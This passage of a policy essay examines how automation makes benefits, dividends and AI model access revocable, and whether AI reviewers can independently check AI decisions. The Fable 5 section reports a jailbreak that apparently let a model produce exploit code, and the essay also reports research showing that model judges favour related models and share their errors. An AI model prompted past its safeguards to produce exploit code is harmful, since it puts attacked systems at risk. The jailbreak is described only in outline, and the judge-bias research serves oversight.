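Legislators rejected the governor's wider plan, which included a sales tax, as unrealistic. The larger dividend would have cost about $1.3 billion more than the one they approved, a difference equal to roughly a fifth of the state's general-purpose budget.

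Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* that Walker, who cut the dividend as governor in 2016, proposed ending it while campaigning to return to office. Each resident would receive a final payment of $10,000, which equals ten years of dividends at the 2026 level but less than three years under the formula. Alaskans do not own a right to future dividends, so they could not refuse the offer or hold out for more as owners could, and the legislature could set the payment at any amount, including zero.

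### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing the income from advanced AI according to how much control over capital each one gives people. The table follows their order, from least control to most, and adds who could stop the income under each scheme.

| Scheme | Who could stop the income, and how | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors could stop giving. | Appeal to their conscience or to public opinion. |
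| Basic income | The legislature could change the law or cut the budget. | Vote, or sue for whatever the law still promised. |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The legislature could spend the fund's income on something else. | Vote, or sue if the state broke the fund's rules. |
| Individually owned capital | A company could stop paying dividends, or the legislature could tax or seize the shares. | Vote as a shareholder, sell the shares, or sue. |
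| Owned capital with a switch | The state could seize the equipment or disable the switch. | Sue, or shut the equipment down. |

Trammell and Ho prefer a sovereign wealth fund to a basic income because it gives the state more control over companies. A government that relies on taxes can lose its revenue when a company moves abroad. If it owns shares, it still receives dividends and can vote on how the company behaves. But Alaska's experience shows that a fund can still leave residents' payments exposed to decisions by their own government. The state's fund made $10.1 billion in a year, and the legislature still paid only a third of the dividend that the formula called for.

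If a legislature set up an AI fund on Alaska's model, the constitution would protect the fund's shares, but the payment to residents would depend on the yearly budget. To protect the payment, the founders would have to write the residents' portion into the constitution and have it paid without an annual vote. Schools and hospitals would then have to manage on whatever money remained, even in a crisis, which is also the problem with Dunleavy's amendment.

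Giving shares directly to individuals avoids the budget vote. The US government must also pay compensation if it takes private property for public use, so a woman with shares in her own name would be in a stronger position than Nestor. But Congress could still tax her dividends heavily, and the company's directors could decide not to pay any. She could respond by selling her shares, unless the scheme forbade it. Trammell and Ho expect some schemes to restrict sales. This would stop people from selling everything in a bad month, but it would also stop them from selling in response to heavy taxes or unpaid dividends.

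Shares also protect only the people who already have them. A child born ten years later would depend on the legislature to continue the scheme, and a majority that already owned shares might not want to pay for hers.

Spreading ownership could also weaken people's control over companies. A public fund with 10% of the shares in a company could press the company's directors to change course, but ten million people splitting that 10% might never organise. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund could sometimes give citizens more influence than shares of their own.

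They also ask why the state should hand out capital at all, since people could use a basic income to buy shares or a family farm. One answer is that people used to living on wages may save too little. Another is that broad ownership protects everyone if it stops a few rich owners of autonomous drones from dominating politics. A public fund might also be able to invest in private companies that small investors cannot.

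The switch is a thought experiment about an extreme form of control. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and could quickly direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then stop production as workers do in a strike, even if their labour was worth nothing. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and warn that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done badly. A hacker who gained control of enough switches could black out a city, and an owner with a grievance might cut the power to a hospital.

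If each person's equipment were small enough to make this harmless, one person's switch would give her little leverage. She would need many others to act with her, and the government could arrest the organisers or disconnect the switches first. The switch would let her threaten whoever had stopped her income, but she would still need a court to decide whether the state owed her anything.

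## Access to AI models under terms of service

Someone who owns none of the machines in an automated economy could still earn a living by directing AI systems that belong to a company. Suppose a bookkeeper can serve 10 clients on her own and 40 with a leading AI model. If each client pays her $200 a month, the model accounts for $6,000 of her $8,000 in monthly revenue, and the company that runs it can end her access in an afternoon. If her competitors keep their access, they can also cut their prices until her remaining 10 clients leave.

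### What a customer holds

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses and developers that use its Claude models. They grant "permission to use the Services", and "permission" is accurate because Anthropic can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. The bookkeeper is in a similar position to the buyer in Hohfeld's example who paid to keep an offer open for a month, except that Anthropic can sometimes suspend her access sooner.

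The provider can suspend a customer's access immediately if it reasonably believes that she or one of her users has broken its rules, that the law forbids it to serve her, or that serving her would cost materially more. It can also suspend her access if one of its own suppliers cuts off its service. It must make reasonable efforts to notify her and to restore access once the cause is resolved, but it owes her nothing for the interruption.

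OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users of ChatGPT outside most of Europe. A user who thinks OpenAI closed her account by mistake "can file an appeal with us by contacting our Support team", and OpenAI reviews the appeal itself. After that, most disputes go to a private arbitrator.

| | Anthropic, business customers | OpenAI, individual users |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for ending access | Any reason, with 30 days' notice | Breach of the rules, a legal duty, or a risk of harm to anyone |
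| Wait before arbitration | 45 days | 60 days |
| Outside forum | One arbitrator, in San Francisco or Dublin | One arbitrator, or a small claims court |
| Class actions | Waived | Waived |
| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

OpenAI's users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account.

Arbitration gives customers an external appeal, but it is slow. If Anthropic suspended the bookkeeper on 1 March, she could not start arbitration before mid-April unless Anthropic agreed to an earlier start. In the meantime, she could ask a court for an urgent order if she could afford a lawyer. The arbitrator would apply terms that Anthropic wrote, which do not let her recover lost profits. If faulty software had suspended 10,000 customers, each would have to bring a separate case, much as Robodebt recipients had to appeal individually.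 The EU's review rights for platform workers would not help her, because she is Anthropic's customer and does not work for it.

### Cursor and its new owner

Large customers can negotiate their own contracts, as the code editor Cursor did with OpenAI. Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's rival xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day.

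OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* praises Cursor and does not accuse it of wrongdoing. OpenAI objected to Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but withheld its future models from Cursor.

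Cursor probably had little to contest. Nobody disputed that it had a new owner, so a judge or arbitrator could have checked little beyond whether OpenAI had cancelled in time.

OpenAI also sells Codex, a competing coding tool, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turns access to models into a means of competing. OpenAI may have had both motives. A customer cannot easily tell which motive is behind a decision when the company judging her trustworthiness also competes with her.

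According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, Cursor's users could keep using OpenAI's models after the cut-off by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, although autocomplete and background agents would not work that way, or by installing OpenAI's Codex extension. They could also choose another company's model within Cursor. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that OpenAI handled only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, so most users could leave OpenAI easily. Those who wanted to keep its models would need permission directly from OpenAI.

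### Fable 5 and the Commerce Department

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a few partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

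Customers learned of the order from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic said that the government had cited national security without giving details, and that the concern seemed to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall. It said that its other models would keep working, but it could not say when Fable 5 would return.

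*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown the government a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the partner was Amazon, whose researchers used Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders can check it because they have access to the other models. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

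The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters to control chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied to foreigners from all countries. It also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything, since the user never receives the model itself. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, though he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export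 controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. It would have had little basis for suing Anthropic, because Anthropic's standard terms allow suspension when the law forbids the service.

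Legion told the court that its survival depended on "continuous access to the most capable models", as Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports. This may overstate the harm, since Fable had been on general release for only three days and Legion could still use older Claude models. The court never weighed the claim because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. The government can therefore still argue that it may send the same kind of letter to any provider. A contract forbidding Anthropic to suspend Legion would not have kept Fable running, because Anthropic itself needed the government's permission.

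### Tools for approved users

A provider can also release a model widely but restrict its most dangerous functions to approved people. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

OpenAI's consumer terms allow appeals over suspended or closed accounts, but not over refused applications for access. A security consultant whom OpenAI turns down therefore has less to rely on than a customer whose account it closes. If OpenAI approves her competitor, he can use that access to find flaws that she cannot, and clients may conclude that he is better at the job.

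For a time, access to Mythos 5 required approval from both Anthropic and the government. Anthropic chose the partners, but after the June order it could restore access only to American organisations that the government had approved. A foreign hospital with the same software flaws as an American one had to wait, however careful its staff were.

### The safety case for a cut-off

A provider has to be able to close a customer's account or withdraw a model when its filters fail to stop someone from using the model to, for example, break into hospital computer systems. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It also expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. Guaranteeing every customer 30 days' access would prevent the provider from cutting off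 an attacker during that time.

This is a strong reason to let the provider act before hearing from the customer, but a weaker reason to let it keep her out for weeks without outside review. Some evidence would have to stay secret, because a customer who learned which prompts had triggered the filter could avoid them next time, but an outside reviewer could still examine it in confidence. Review would also be expensive, since criminals would appeal too. A reviewer who wrongly restored an attacker's access could cause irreversible harm.

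Partial restrictions would reduce the harm from some of these mistakes. When Fable's filters block a request, the software sends it to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A provider could similarly block a suspected hacker's security work but let her continue her bookkeeping while somebody investigated. That would not be safe for every suspect, because someone planning an attack can disguise parts of it as ordinary work.

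Anthropic asked for something like outside review when the government cut it off. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's customers have no comparable protection against the company. Anthropic could reply that customers can switch to a rival, while it answers to only one government. The strength of that reply depends on how good the alternatives are.

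### Running an open model instead

The alternative that is hardest to revoke is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. Nobody can remotely disable a copy that runs on its user's own machine. In Hohfeld's terms, the user has a practical immunity for that copy, although the developer may stop publishing new models.

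A four-month gap might matter very little to the bookkeeper, because her clients' invoices are no harder than they were four months ago. It could matter more to Legion, because its rivals may have the newest models. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months, an open model four months behind would manage tasks only half as long.

The gap between open and closed models also limits what a provider can achieve by banning someone. If open models reach a dangerous capability four months after closed ones, a banned attacker has to wait only four months for a model that nobody can cut off. He might not have had to wait at all for the technique behind the Fable order, because Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer of open-weight models, could produce the same demonstration. As the gap narrows, honest customers can leave more easily and bans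 do less to contain misuse. Epoch's figure describes general capability, so the gap in hacking or bookkeeping may be larger or smaller.

Most individuals can't afford the hardware needed to run the strongest open models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A server with eight such chips, rented at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, costs $14,400 a month, almost twice the bookkeeper's revenue. If 500 people could share it, each would pay about $29 a month.

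Most people would therefore use a hosting company, which has its own terms. They could switch to another host of the same model, but several hosts may rent their computers from the same cloud supplier. The industry is also concentrated. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models, and Amazon researchers wrote the report that led to the Fable order. A customer banned by a large cloud company could lose several models at once. An American sanctions order could cut her off from all the American clouds, much as the judges of the International Criminal Court lost their cards and online accounts under sanctions.

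Switching also takes work. Suppose a small firm has 200 automated tasks built around one model, and each takes two hours to adapt and test on another. One person would need ten weeks, but Anthropic's notice period is 30 days. The firm could prepare by keeping a second model ready, but it would then have to maintain both.

### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. The provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move and hand over the customer's data in a usable form. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for the switch. The Act covers cloud software as well as rented computers, so it probably applies to many AI services,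 although its definitions do not mention AI models.

The bookkeeper could use these rules to take her prompts, files and past results to another provider, but not the model. The Act also lets the old provider withhold its trade secrets. If it had adapted a model to her clients' accounts, it might argue that the adapted version was a trade secret. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure have to help a customer get comparable results from the new service.

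The rules are designed for a customer who has decided to leave and has time to do it. They do not require a provider to keep serving someone it has suspended for suspected misuse. She might recover her files within weeks, but she would still need another provider willing to accept her, and her clients would expect their accounts at the end of the month.

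## Whether an automated reviewer can be independent

Someone who has lost a payment, an account or access to an AI model gains little from an appeal if the reviewer repeats the first mistake. When software made the first decision, other software could review it in minutes, and an agency with thousands of appeals waiting has good reason to want that. The review is less useful the more often both programs get the same case wrong.

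### How many errors survive a second look

Consider only people who qualify for a benefit, so that every refusal is a mistake. The first decision-maker wrongly refuses a share *e*₁ of them, and the reviewer would wrongly refuse a share *e*₂ if it saw them all. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both are wrong about the same person is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

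The first term is the chance that both err if their errors are independent, and the second adds the extra overlap. Dividing the total by *e*₁ gives the share of wrong refusals that are upheld on appeal. In the table, both error rates are 10%.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both are wrong | Share of first errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
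| 1 | 10% | 100% |

When the error rates are equal, a correlation of 0.6 has the same effect as a reviewer who copies the first decision in 60% of cases and judges the other 40% independently. Out of 100 wrong refusals, the reviewer upholds 60 by copying and another 4 by making a fresh mistake in the 40 cases judged independently.

A more accurate reviewer only partly makes up for a high correlation. At *r* = 0.6, halving the reviewer's error rate to 5% leaves 44% of the first check's errors uncorrected, while halving the correlation instead leaves 37%. South Africa's grant tribunal, which sees only the information used in the first check, probably has a correlation close to 1. The calculation also assumes that the people who appeal are typical of everyone wrongly refused.

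### Whether different models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Upgrading both the first system and the reviewer could therefore make the reviewer less independent.

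Those figures show which wrong answers models choose, but the formula needs the correlation between two models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and three other sets of 1,000 items gave 0.33 to 0.44. If two models each made errors in 10% of benefit cases, and those errors had a correlation of 0.39, the second model would fail to catch 45% of the first model's errors.

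Switching developers barely helped in Kohli's main test, where the average correlation was 0.39 for models from different developers and 0.44 for models from the same one. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, Gemini also failed on about 74% of the items that Claude got wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Each model erred on roughly a third of the items, partly because Kohli included many on which people disagree.

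*SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger benefit from switching model families in a product-labelling task, where errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. If each model erred 10% of the time, a related reviewer would miss 58% of the first model's errors and an unrelated reviewer would miss 41%. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor of shared errors than the developer's name. They measured how well a program could compress two models' answers together, which indicates how many patterns the answers share. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

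Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The figure is therefore unsuitable for the formula.

The tests closest to benefit decisions concern hiring. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. They then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected may have been unsuitable.

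Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined about 4 million applications that one company's software had screened using applicants' results in computer games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. Even if they are right about hiring, running the same algorithm again on the same file defeats the purpose of an appeal, because it cannot catch the first decision's errors.

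None of these experiments involved an appeal. In an appeal, a claimant can submit new evidence, which the models in these tests never received, and many benefit decisions depend more on records than on judgement. The exact correlations may not carry over to benefit or account decisions, but they are reason enough not to assume that a different model is independent. An agency could test a reviewer's independence by running it on past cases with verified answers and counting how many of the first system's errors it repeats.

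### Models that judge related models

A reviewing model may also have to assess reasons that another model wrote. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers tended to accept a wrong answer that it would also have given, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested for favouritism with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The models made 9,312 comparisons between answers to 194 prompts, and none judged its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. The comparison with other judges matters, since a model may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this problem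 by checking each model's scores against independent judgments of quality.

Other results are mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high for their quality, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families but that a Qwen judge was harsher on its own, which is the opposite of what Awuni and colleagues found. Favouritism seems to depend on the model and the task.

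A larger problem that Awuni and colleagues found was that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs. If a model that unstable had to weigh an agency's reasons against a claimant's, the result could depend on whose document came first. The study tested older models on general prompts, so a tribunal would need to test its own model on real files.

### People who check software

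A human reviewer can also copy the first decision. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present.

Automation bias is not inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did their usual work. In many of the other studies, paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In an image-identification experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their own answer to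 wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Participants had given their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have kept both rates low.

The most encouraging evidence is a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Child-protection workers received an algorithm's predictions while deciding which reports to investigate. They did not follow the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. But these workers were making a first decision, whereas an appeal reviewer has to overturn one their institution has already made.

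The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. Reviewers can make their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and give reasons whether or not they agree with it. Managers can give reviewers enough time to think, and can audit a sample of the cases where they agreed.

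Those remedies address reviewers' deference to the machine but not their deference to the employer. Uber's reviewers in Kraków and the Robodebt officials who misled the Ombudsman were human, but they all worked for the administrator. The National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* summarises a new California law that will require a "human in the loop" for dismissals and discipline from July 2027. If that human is one of the employer's managers, the worker still has only an internal review.

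### What AI can do for appeals

Speed is a strong argument for using AI in appeals. In June 2024, Nevada had more than 10,000 unprocessed unemployment appeals, according to Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*, and staff took an average of three hours on each. At that rate, the backlog would take about 30,000 hours of work to clear.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes how the state's employment department planned to use a Google tool to reduce this work. A state referee still hears the evidence. The tool then reads the documents, applies Nevada law and drafts a ruling in five minutes, and the referee spends 10 to 30 minutes checking it. At 35 minutes each, drafting and checking rulings for 10,000 appeals would take fewer than 6,000 hours. A simple case that a referee can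 finish in 10 minutes would take longer with the tool.

The project took longer than expected, and the backlog subsided before the tool was ready. In tests with old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, although the department's director says that staff have fixed both problems. The contract requires that 90% of the tool's decisions be correct, as judged by state workers. Nevada claimed a cut of up to 75% in response times in NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the tool was not yet in regular use. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, says that the department has since introduced the tool and that claimants cannot opt out.

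None of these figures measures how often referees correct a wrong draft. If one draft in ten is wrong and referees miss 64% of the errors, about 6% of the rulings will be wrong. A further appeal might not help, because a court cannot replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact, according to a Nevada legal-aid lawyer quoted by Engadget. Referees have an advantage over someone who sees only the draft, because they heard the witnesses. They could record a provisional decision before opening the draft.

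Private arbitration has moved in the same direction. In November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), an American arbitration organisation, made an AI arbitrator available for construction disputes that two parties argue only in writing. According to *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026), the software identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator decides the case and signs the award. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that AAA-ICDR forecasts savings of 20% to 25% in time and about 35% in cost. AAA-ICDR also treats the parties as the first level of human oversight, which suits a construction company with lawyers better than a pensioner without legal help.

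AI could give that pensioner some of the help a lawyer would, by explaining a refusal and drafting her reply, as appeal services for patients already do. Agencies can also make their own letters clearer. Indiana's workforce agency has used Google's Gemini model to rewrite 58 documents in plain language, with staff checking each one, according to WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents*. The agency hopes this will reduce mistakes and appeals. Fewer appeals would be good if claimants had been appealing out of confusion, but a clear letter should also show some people that they have grounds to appeal.

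Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a broader case. He argues that agencies became harder for courts and the public to understand as they took on more technical work. Lawmakers and courts responded by demanding records and reasons, which slowed agencies down and eventually made government as a whole harder to follow. AI could let outsiders search those records cheaply and find the assumptions behind a decision. Caputo calls a government that its overseers can understand "scrutable", and proposes three rules for reaching that state:

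- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would need the same legal process as a change to the rule.
- Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its system against set standards, instead of deferring to its expertise.

The second rule would address changes like Robodebt's, in which software began averaging incomes that staff had previously checked. The third carries more risk for individuals. A system can pass an audit with 99% accuracy and still have the wrong birth date for the 68-year-old woman, so deference to the audit must not prevent her from proving her age. The audit would also mean little if the agency chose the auditor and the test cases.

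### Records, money and orders

Using different software does not help a reviewer that reads the same wrong record as the original system. Suppose that 70 of 100 wrong refusals come from an out-of-date employment database and 30 from software misreading a correct file. A reviewer with independent software and a 10% error rate would catch 27 of the 30 misreadings but none of the database errors, so 73 wrong refusals would remain. To catch the database errors, the reviewer needs to accept claimants' documents and obtain records directly from employers and banks. The hiring software that Bommasani and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, because it reused an applicant's game results for any new application within 330 days.

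Money can also make a reviewer dependent. In Nevada, the department that administers unemployment benefits bought the tool that drafts rulings on appeals against its own decisions. A supplier that wants its contract renewed has reason to make its product suit the agency, much as tribunal members may worry about reappointment. A review body with its own budget could choose its own software and keep its test cases secret from the agency and the supplier. It would still depend on the supplier to keep the model running, and would need another way to hear cases if the supplier stopped doing so. The conflict of interest would be greater if an arbitrator used Claude to draft a ruling on whether Anthropic had wrongly suspended a customer.

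Finally, the reviewer must be able to make the administrator act. Software that read every appeal might detect within days that hundreds involved the same faulty calculation, a pattern that individual members of Australia's tribunal could easily miss. The reviewer would then need the power to make the administrator correct its software by a fixed date and reopen the cases of people who never appealed. Otherwise the administrator could correct one case at a time, as Robodebt's did.

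## What the cases share and which designs keep claims contestable

In most of the seven cases, an outsider could correct a single decision but had much less power over the rule behind it.

| Entitlement | Who sets the condition | Who decides | External appeal | What it could change | Exit | What altered the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's relief grant | The minister | The agency's software | A tribunal that may not see new evidence, and the courts | Tribunal: one refusal. Courts: the rules | None | A settlement in 2022; a wider court order is on hold |
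| Australian benefits under Robodebt | Parliament, though the software applied another rule | The department's software | A tribunal, then the Federal Court | Tribunal: one debt. Court: in practice, the method | None | The government's concession in court |
| Medicare Advantage coverage | Congress and Medicare's administrators | The insurer | Outside reviewers, judges and courts | Usually one denial | Another plan, usually only at set times of year | For those who appealed, mostly the insurer's own reversal |
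| Platform work in Europe | The platform | Its software and staff | Courts | One account and, under the new directive, the software | Another app, if it has enough work | Court orders, fines and new law |
| USDT stablecoins | Tether, within the law | Tether | Courts | One freeze | Selling before a freeze | Usually nothing, since Tether lifts few freezes |
| Alaska's dividend | The legislature | The legislature and governor, each year | Courts | Eligibility, but not the amount | None | The yearly budget |
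| Access to AI models | The provider, and sometimes the government | The provider | An arbitrator or a court | One account | Rival or open-weight models | For Fable 5, the government's withdrawal of its order |

In these cases, rules changed for everyone when an organised group went to court, a government gave way, or lawmakers intervened, never because someone won an ordinary appeal. The Australian case *Amato*, which concerned one person's debt, comes closest to an exception, but only because the government conceded.

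Most remedies also came too late for people who depended on the money. Robodebt continued for 32 months after Carney's first ruling against it, and South African applicants have waited 22 months for a court order to take effect. Medicare's fast appeal for nursing-facility patients is quick enough, but it gives them barely a day to request it.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the argument that automation turns claims into permissions. Medicare insurers reversed four-fifths of appealed denials on internal review, so a review by the administrator can be worth having. Alaska's dividend cut didn't involve software. The argument also implies that appeal bodies will depend on the administrator, but the clearest example, South Africa's tribunal, does so mainly because a regulation keeps out new evidence. Most of these cases became well known because something went wrong, so they show how protections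 fail but not how often.

### Notice and a hearing before payment stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York cut people off welfare. Officials gave a recipient seven days' notice and let her object in writing, but she could get a hearing in person only after the money had stopped. The court held that the hearing must come before the payments stop. The recipient must be told the reasons and allowed to speak, present evidence, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. Someone who took no part in the original decision must decide the case on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. The judges reasoned that a person wrongly cut off loses "the very means by which to live" while she waits, which also makes it harder to fight the decision.

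Justice Hugo Black dissented. He expected that a government unable to stop payments quickly would investigate applicants for longer before paying them, which would delay the first payment to people in need.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court refused to require a hearing before the government stopped paying Social Security disability benefits. It told judges to weigh what the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure was to make a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. George Eldridge lost under this test because his benefit did not depend on poverty and the court thought a hearing would add little to written medical reports. The two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of appealed decisions, a gap similar to the one between error rates and appeal success rates in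 Medicare. Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that Eldridge had lost his house and furniture after the payments stopped, and that his whole family was sleeping in one bed.

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has recently tried both suspending payments first and giving notice first. It pays child benefit, worth £27.05 a week for a first child in 2026, to parents who live in the UK. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC matched claims with airline data to look for parents who had left the country. The data recorded planned journeys, so a family that cancelled its flight could appear to have emigrated. So could someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned by road through the Republic of Ireland.

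Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and in each case stopped the payment before hearing from the parent. In a pilot the year before, it had first excluded parents whose payroll records showed they still worked in the UK. It dropped that check because only temporary staff were available and it considered the check too complicated for them. For travel to most European countries, parents received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. HMRC says staff, not software, decided on each suspension, but those staff used the same incomplete travel data.

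PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that payments had resumed for 17,048 families. That number overstates how many suspensions were wrongful. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament in a letter that by 27 July HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and found about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible.

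Even these figures are uncertain in both directions. HMRC had let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some ineligible families may have passed the check. PublicTechnology also reported that HMRC presumed 5,600 people had left the country because they had not answered its letters and calls. As with Robodebt, some of them may never have received a letter.

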